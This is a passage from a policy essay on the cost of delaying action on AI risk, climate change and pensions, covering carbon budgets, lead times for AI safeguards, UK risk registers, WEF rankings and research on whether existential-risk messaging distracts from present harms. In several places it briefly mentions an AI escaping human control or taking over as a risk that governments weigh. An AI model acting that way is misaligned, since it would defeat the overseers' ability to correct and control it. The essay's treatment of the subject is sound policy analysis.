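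| 1.7°C | about 480 | 22 years | 2 years |
| 2°C | about 1,010 | 47 years | 27 years |

A ten-year delay would make it impossible in practice to limit warming to 1.7°C, and limiting it to 2°C would require emissions cuts about 75% steeper. The carbon budgets for these limits are uncertain and could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, depending on how far people reduce methane and other pollutants.

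The United Nations Environment Programme has concluded that warming will pass 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in the programme's most favourable scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and then declines. That would require countries to cut emissions by 45% from 2025 levels by 2035, but their current pledges amount to 11–15%. Further effort is worthwhile even after a threshold is passed. The climate scientist Andrew Weaver told PBS that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage.

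Estimates of the extra cost of waiting depend heavily on the model. In 2014 the White House Council of Economic Advisers reviewed modelling studies and estimated that each decade of delay raises the cost of meeting a given climate target by about 40% on average. One reason is that people keep building power stations and boilers that they then have to scrap early. Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since that estimate. Falling prices are a reason to delay some purchases, but prices have fallen largely because people bought and built so much of this equipment.

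An extra 0.2°C would bring more dangerous heat, heavier rain and higher seas. Scientists are confident about the direction of these effects but less sure how large they will be in a particular place. The claim that climate change could end civilisation or kill everyone is far more disputed, and even Ord considers such an outcome very unlikely this century. The case for acting early on climate change doesn't depend on this claim, because the likely damage is already large.

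### AI

Protective measures take different lengths of time. In November 2023 Britain opened a government institute to test AI models, and the institute published its first results within about six months. The European Union's AI Act came into force a little over three years after the European Commission proposed it, and many of its duties were due to start later. Countries spent more than a decade negotiating the ban on chemical weapons and another four years bringing it into force. Nobody knows how long the necessary AI safety research will take.

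The table combines rough lead times with the invented timeline from the first section. Each figure is the chance that AI arrives before that measure is ready.

| Measure | Assumed lead time | Work starts now | Work starts ten years later | Added by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | 1 year | 6% | 64% | 58 points |
| Law | 3 years | 28% | 66% | 38 points |
| Research on a safeguard | 5 years | 43% | 69% | 26 points |
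| International treaty | 10 years | 63% | 74% | 11 points |

A fixed ten-year delay does the most damage to measures that are quick to set up, because without it they would probably have been ready in time. It does less damage to a treaty, which would often come too late even if work began today. But governments could wait for a warning instead of a fixed date. If they could count on a clear one two years ahead, they could put off setting up a testing body until it came, but they would need to start on a treaty sooner.

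These results depend on the forecast. The expert panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI in the strict sense by 2039. On that forecast, a law that takes three years to complete, begun at the end of 2036, would come too late in about 20% of cases instead of 66%, and the delay would add less than 20 percentage points to the chance of being too late.

To turn the added probability into a loss, a government also has to estimate how much the measure would help:

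expected deaths from delay = added chance of being unprepared × reduction in the risk of extinction × population

If having the five-year safeguard ready in time would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point, delaying it by ten years adds 0.255 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or about 20 million, expected deaths. If the safeguard would lower the risk by only a hundredth of a point, the delay adds about 200,000, and if the safeguard doesn't work, the delay adds none.

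This loss would never appear in a government's accounts. If a government delays its AI safeguards and everyone dies, nobody will be left to record the loss, and if nothing goes wrong, the delay will seem harmless even if the danger was real. Workers who pay a higher payroll tax, by contrast, can see the cost on their payslips.

### The cost of acting too early

Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that governments should prepare for early AI because being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. They accept part of it but warn that people could use it to justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed rules could favour large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage open-source developers and obstruct defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people never pursued.

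They therefore sort policies by how much each depends on the date.

| Policy | Dependence on timelines | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Government expertise, testing of AI systems, monitoring of trends, international forums | Useful on any timeline | Now |
| Support for research, training and computing infrastructure | Useful on any timeline | Continuously |
| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Assume short timelines | When AI shows dangerous capabilities, planning for the shorter plausible dates |
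| Waiting to see how jobs change | Assumes long timelines | When effects on jobs appear, with the support systems built beforehand |

Labour policy can only partly follow events, as the last row shows. A government can wait to see which workers need help, but it may need years to pass laws and set up systems for retraining and unemployment insurance. If AI replaced many office workers within a year or two, a government without those systems would be too late to help them.

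The third row has a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one caused a dramatic change in policy. A plan to act later also depends on how well governments monitor AI, and they would need access to systems before release to discover a dangerous capability in time.

Sorting policies into these rows is a judgement, so people can disagree about where each one belongs. A small testing team is useful on almost any timeline, but requiring a licence for every large AI model would cost much more if dangerous systems were decades away.

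### Could the slow risks wait for AI?

Some people who expect advanced AI to arrive soon argue that governments should spend money on making it safe instead of on cutting emissions or repairing pensions, and leave those problems to the AI. They reason that if AI will soon invent cheap clean energy and make everyone much richer, money spent on those problems now may be wasted.

The argument is stronger than it may sound. Suppose meeting a climate target costs 1 unit if countries start now and 1.4 units if they wait ten years, as in the White House estimate. Let *p* be the chance that within those ten years AI arrives, stays under control and reduces the cost to *k*. Waiting is cheaper on average if

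p × k + (1 − p) × 1.4 < 1

Waiting is cheaper when *p* is above 29% if AI would do the job at no cost, or above 44% if AI would only halve the original cost.

But *p* depends on several conditions all being met. The invented timeline gives a 63% chance of transformative AI within ten years. With an 80% chance that people keep control of it and a 50% chance that it transforms energy use within the same period, *p* is about 25%. Waiting is then slightly worse than acting now, but a forecaster more confident about AI could find that waiting is better.

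The formula also leaves out the harm that the extra emissions do before anyone removes them. Removing the gas would not restore lost species or bring back people who had died in heatwaves. It would also be an enormous job. The Global Carbon Project estimates that new methods of removing carbon dioxide, which exclude planting trees, now offset less than 30 minutes of each year's fossil emissions, or about 2 million tonnes. To remove the 433 billion tonnes from a ten-year delay within 50 years, we would need about 4,000 times as much capacity. At an assumed price of $100 a tonne, this would cost $43 trillion. AI might lower the price a great deal, but people would still have to build and power the machines.

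Governments can also delay some climate policies and not others. Preventing methane leaks and replacing old coal plants with cheaper solar power save money or pay off quickly, so they make sense even if AI transforms energy in 2037. Waiting is easier to justify for very expensive projects that would take decades to pay off and that new technology could make obsolete.

Faster growth should make pensions more affordable, though the trustees' figures suggest that ordinary growth would help only a little. When they raised their forecast of real wage growth for the next decade from 1.44% to 1.72% a year, the 75-year shortfall fell by only 0.10 percentage points, out of more than four. One reason is that higher wages also lead to higher pensions.

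AI could even make Social Security's finances worse while making the country richer. The system gets 91% of its revenue from a tax on wages. Suppose national income doubles, but the share paid as wages falls from 60% to 20%. Total wages then fall by a third, and so does revenue from the tax if the rate stays the same. Congress could tax the owners of AI companies instead, but that would take a new law, which Congress might not pass.

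The gains could be divided just as unevenly between countries. The people who would suffer most from delayed climate policy often live in countries with no large AI companies to tax.

### Could delaying AI be dangerous too?

The delays discussed so far postpone protection against a risk. Slowing AI itself could give safety researchers more time, but it would also postpone any help safe AI could provide against other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs these effects by comparing risks that accumulate over time, such as asteroid strikes, with the one-time risk of creating superintelligent AI.

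The paper starts from a rough guess that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. For the risk that a delay adds, it uses Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics, which total about 0.32% per century, or 0.0032% a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

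Engineered diseases and other new technologies are a better reason to hurry, since safe AI might help people defend against them. By Ord's estimates, all existential risks other than AI total roughly 7% per century, or 0.07% a year. That is about a fifteenth of the assumed benefit of a year's research. If safety research lowered AI risk from 10% to zero over 50 years, each year would remove 0.2 points, about three times the yearly risk from everything else. Delay would increase the total risk only if another year of research lowered AI risk by less than 0.07 points.

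Researchers might make little progress until they have more advanced systems to study, or a pause might let companies stockpile chips and then advance more suddenly. No measurement supports the guess of one point a year, so the calculation is more useful for working out how much progress a delay would need to achieve than for deciding whether to delay.

Counting only existential risk also leaves out the ordinary deaths that AI might prevent. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If safe AI could immediately prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. A government that counts only living people would weigh those deaths the same as a 0.075-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. A year's delay that reduced AI risk by one percentage point would therefore save far more lives than were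 lost by waiting, but a reduction of 0.05 points would save fewer.

The final table compares delays in protective work, leaving aside delays to AI itself.

| | AI | Climate change | Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | About a year for a testing body, several years for laws and research, perhaps more than a decade for a treaty | Decades to replace power stations, vehicles and heating | A law can act quickly, but workers need decades to adjust their savings |
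| Reversibility | None after an existential catastrophe | Warming lasts for centuries unless people remove carbon dioxide on a vast scale | Congress can change taxes and benefits, but can't make up for hardship people have already suffered |
| Warning signs | Tests of AI systems and AI's share of research, which may give little notice | Yearly measurements of emissions and temperature | Yearly forecasts, with an expected date for the funds to run out |
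| Cost of a ten-year delay | For a three-year law, 38 points more chance of being too late on the invented timeline, or under 20 on the panel's | About 0.2°C of extra warming and much steeper cuts afterwards | A tax rise of about 5.1 points instead of 4.25, after at least two years of reduced benefits |

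## How governments and the public rank fast and slow risks

Governments rarely compare risks by working out how much harm a delay would do in each case. They more often rely on lists that officials draw up or on surveys of what leaders and experts worry about. The method affects which risks look urgent, and some methods leave out AI, climate change or pensions.

### Britain's two lists

Britain lists acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, separately from chronic ones. The acute list is the National Risk Register, whose July 2026 edition has 87 individual risks and 8 linked scenarios. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score each risk. They describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario's impact and likelihood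 from 1 to 5.

The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including those to people, essential services and the economy. The likelihood score rises by one each time the chance grows fivefold, from 1 for less than 0.2% to 5 for more than 25%. A new pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, a chance of 5–25%.

For accidents and natural hazards, the likelihood score is the chance that the event happens within five years. For deliberate attacks, it is the chance within two years, because such threats change faster. A score of 5% therefore means about 1% a year for an accident or natural hazard, but about 2.5% a year for an attack.

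The UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis covers AI, climate change and the ageing population, but does not score or rank them. The government says methods based on probability work less well for problems that are continuous and affect many systems at once. Officials instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks could make each other worse. According to the entry on AI, for example, automation could reduce tax revenue if fewer people have jobs, which would make pensions harder to pay for.

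The UK Government has said it left chronic risks out of the register to keep it usable for emergency planners. This is sensible, since a fire service needs a flood plan more than a projection of warming in 2080. But a minister can't use the two lists to decide whether the next £1 million should go to flood defences, AI safeguards or pensions.

The register still covers climate change indirectly, through its effect on emergencies such as floods. About 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, and climate change could raise this to 8 million by 2050. But the flood scores cover only a five-year window, so they mostly reflect today's danger. The register doesn't cover a pension shortfall, even indirectly, because a shortfall doesn't call for an emergency response.

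AI is the hardest of the three to classify. Lost jobs and biased decisions fit the government's description of a chronic risk, but an AI that escaped human control could be an acute one. In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk. The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis does not discuss loss of control, but Parallel Parliament records that the technology department's AI risk register does.

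Suppose officials did score the risk of losing control of AI. In the invented timeline from the first section, transformative AI has a 43% chance of arriving within five years. If officials thought its arrival had a 10% chance of quickly leading to catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 4.3%, a likelihood score of 3. If they put the chance of arrival at only 5%, the overall chance would be 0.5%, a score of 2. So even a large disagreement about timelines would change the likelihood score by only one point.

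The impact score would be 5 in both cases, the same as for a pandemic. The scale stops there, so a disaster that kills hundreds of thousands of people gets the same score as one that kills everyone. Officials might also exclude extinction from the start as a highly unlikely extreme.

One way to compare fast and slow risks is by their effect on public finances. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025), from Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, covers both sudden shocks and long-term trends. This makes it easier to compare a pandemic with an ageing population, but the effect on public finances is a poor measure of a disaster that would kill everyone.

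### The Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks fast and slow risks together. The Forum, which hosts the yearly Davos meeting of business and political leaders, asked people in its network to rate the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. It then ranked the risks by average score.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
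|---|---|---|
| Trade wars, sanctions and similar conflicts | 1 | 19 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Inadequate public infrastructure and social protection, including pensions | 20 | 21 |
| Critical change to Earth systems, such as collapsing ice sheets | 24 | 3 |
| Harmful effects of AI | 30 | 5 |

AI rises further between the two rankings than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either thought the harm was distant or counted it under other headings, such as misinformation or war. They answered in August and September 2025, before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Most of them evidently did not expect serious harm from AI by 2028.

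AI's rank also depends on how the Forum asks the question. When it asked people to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4% chose AI, putting it eighth. AI can rank that high and still come 30th in the two-year ranking because the first question counts only each person's top choice, while the two-year ranking averages everyone's answers, including those of people who think the danger is minor.

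The World Economic Forum does not ask respondents for a probability, so its rankings do not measure risk. A score of 5 could mean an almost certain moderate harm or a small chance of disaster. The scale also stops at 7. If one respondent in ten expects AI to kill everyone and rates it 7, while the others rate it 3, AI's average is 3.4. A risk that everyone rates 4 would rank higher, even if it threatened far fewer lives.

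Respondents rated risks well outside their own fields, and their ratings counted equally regardless of expertise. About 38% came from business, 24% from universities and 10% from government, and more than a third lived in Europe.

A risk's rank can also change when the danger itself has not. In the two-year ranking, extreme weather fell from second to fourth place in a year, and critical change to Earth systems fell seven places. The severity scores of all the environmental risks also fell, although the climate had not become any safer. Respondents had become more worried about trade conflicts and the economy.

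The choice of categories makes slow risks particularly hard to find. The World Economic Forum treats climate change and ageing as "structural forces" that influence other risks, so it ranks neither. It spreads the effects of climate change over several entries. It also puts pensions in the same entry as housing, schools, healthcare and sanitation, so the entry's rank is almost no guide to how seriously respondents take pensions.

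Even experts' concerns can differ from their field's estimates of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing other people's. The 272 experts rated the severity of AI risks in their own areas, and each chose three top concerns from all 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th among the concerns but 20th for severity.

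The same experts were much more alarmed than the Forum's respondents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But harm counts as catastrophic if it involves either more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, and the financial threshold is far easier to reach.

The public has rated climate change as a more serious problem than AI. In GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023), a poll across 31 countries and territories, 64% of people called climate change a very serious problem and 26% said the same of AI. Opinions about AI may have changed a great deal since then.

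Surveys like these are still useful for showing what people in power are thinking about. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), only one technological risk was among the top concerns for the next ten years in the 2022 survey, and now there are three. That is good evidence that leaders pay more attention to technology, which can affect what they fund, but it doesn't show how much the danger has grown.

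### Why elected governments put off slow problems

A government may know that a slow problem is serious and still do little about it. The usual explanation is that the costs of acting come before the next election and the benefits after it. The political scientist Alan Jacobs tested this explanation in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) by comparing pension reforms in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Some governments imposed costs early to benefit later pensioners, so elections alone can't explain why others did not.

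Jacobs argued that politicians make long-term investments when three conditions hold: they feel safe enough from punishment at the next election, they believe the policy will bring larger benefits later, and they can overcome opposition from the groups that would have to pay. In Canada's 1997 pension reform, the federal and provincial governments acted together, which made it harder for voters to blame one party.

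Voters can also give politicians little reason to spend on prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared government spending on disasters in American counties with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though the study estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters who receive relief know that the government helped them, but they don't see the flood damage that a barrier prevented.

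Some of this applies to AI. If a safeguard works, voters will see nothing happen. A few large companies bear the cost of safeguards and can lobby against them, and a politician who slows AI down may have to give up economic growth before the next election.

The timing may be different, though. A pension reform passed today mostly helps people decades from now, but if the forecasts for 2027 are right, politicians now in office will face the consequences of AI. The obstacle to action would then be Jacobs's condition about belief rather than a short electoral horizon, because many politicians doubt that the danger is real or that a particular safeguard would reduce it. Nobody can calculate a figure like Healy and Malhotra's $15 for AI safeguards, since there have been no AI catastrophes to compare.

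After a flood, a government can win back some support by helping the victims. It could do the same after a limited AI accident, but relief may be impossible after an existential catastrophe, so politicians who are used to responding well after disasters could not rely on that skill.

Voters' concerns could lead governments to prioritise some AI risks over others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The paper recommends campaigning on everyday concerns to build support for regulation in general. That could work for rules that address several dangers, such as independent testing, but a law that protects children from chatbots might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

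### Too much attention to AI, or too little

Many critics think the risk of human extinction from AI already gets too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called on people to stop talking about a future AI "doomsday" while AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also considered fears for human existence exaggerated. The committee said these fears must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

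*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a more detailed version of this distraction argument from articles and interviews. The argument is that warnings about extinction make AI sound immensely powerful, which attracts investment, and make technology executives seem like the natural experts on regulation. Companies can then talk about future systems instead of the harm their products do now, and politicians can write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

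Most of these critics want more attention for AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation. A similar argument applies to climate change and pensions, because a minister who spends a month on the risk of human extinction from AI has a month less for problems that are certain to arrive.

People who worry about extinction make the opposite complaint. In 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Ord estimates that AI is about a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe this century. Yet the Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023, while spending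 on AI safety that year was probably well under $1 billion.

This contrast is less damning than it looks, because much of the climate money pays for things like solar farms and railways, which people would need in some form anyway, while the AI figure is mostly for research. Ord's estimates also leave out climate damage short of an existential catastrophe, and preventing that damage is the main reason for climate spending. The figures do show that AI safety has not taken a noticeable share of climate funding.

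The distraction argument combines the claims that attention is limited, that AI risk takes some of it from other problems, and that this is a mistake. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next.

### Limited attention and limited worry

According to the "finite pool of worry" theory in psychology, people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Covid-19 gave researchers a chance to test this, because a large new worry arrived suddenly. If the theory is right, concern about climate change should have fallen.

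Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, 2021). They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than Covid-19. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues measured attention and worry separately (*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, 2023). As people paid more attention to Covid-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less.

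*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found that from 2019 to 2021, people posted fewer tweets about climate change when there were more Covid-19 cases and deaths, even though more people were using Twitter and wildfires in the United States burned a larger area in 2020 and 2021. The paper presents this as support for a finite pool of worry, but a tweet is better evidence of what someone is thinking about that day than of how worried they are, so the results still fit those of Sisco and colleagues.

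*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Overall, though, the studies provide stronger evidence that people's attention is limited than that their worry is.

Attention may matter more than worry for policy. Ministers can worry about many problems at once, but they have limited time for meetings, and a parliament can debate only so many bills in a year. Covid-19 was a far larger shock than any news about AI so far, so AI would probably draw less attention away from other problems than the pandemic did.

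### Whether AI risk displaces other concerns

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction claim in 2024, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. Everyone then rated what AI could cause, how likely those effects were or how large they would be.

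People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become consistently less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing these harms. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

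One exception came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was just short of statistical significance after adjusting for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger and partly meant to check such results, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance.

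The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, because participants answered right after reading. Participants could also rate every problem as serious, without having to choose between them as they would with a budget. The experiments compared AI risks only with each other. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their main article gives no results for climate change or pensions.

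Effects on institutions are harder to test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulation an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

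Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of such effects. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in AI investment than warnings about extinction. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Internet searches about AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose, and AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding.

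These examples show that present harms remained a political issue, but they don't show that those harms got as much attention as they would have without the warnings. If funding for AI ethics grew by 10% but would have grown by 30% without the warnings, the warnings were still a distraction. One author also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, defends the same general conclusion but concedes that attention can be limited in politics.

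There is even less evidence that AI has drawn attention away from climate change. The Forum's rankings suggest it hasn't, at least among respondents. Environmental risks fell in the two-year ranking while AI ranked 30th, near the bottom, so fear of AI can't have been the main cause. Trade conflict and economic worries rose much more.

Concern about AI doesn't always compete with concern about the climate, and may sometimes lead people to think about it. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment, and more were very concerned about it than about the effects of air travel or meat production. This worry is different from the fear that AI could cause extinction.

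### When a shift of attention is a mistake

If AI takes some attention from slower problems, whether that is a mistake depends on how much the work on each problem gains or loses, not on which problem is larger. Moving one official from a climate department of 500 to an AI team of 20 shrinks the department by 0.2% and enlarges the team by 5%. If returns to extra staff diminish quickly in both places, the move could do a lot of good even if climate change is the bigger problem. It would be a mistake if the AI team had no useful work to do, or if the official had been about to close a coal plant.

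If Congress has time for only one major bill this year and chooses AI, postponing pension reform by a year adds roughly 0.08 percentage points to the payroll tax increase eventually needed. A year's delay in cutting global emissions adds at most about 0.02°C of warming. A useful AI law could easily be worth either delay.

Slow problems can be postponed repeatedly because the same reasoning applies again each year. Each delay does little harm compared with the latest emergency, so a legislature can make a reasonable choice every year and still reach 2034 with no pension reform. Canada's pension law guards against this. If ministers can't agree on how to fix a projected shortfall, contributions rise automatically and pensions temporarily stop rising with inflation. Such a rule lets politicians turn to a faster problem without neglecting the slower one.
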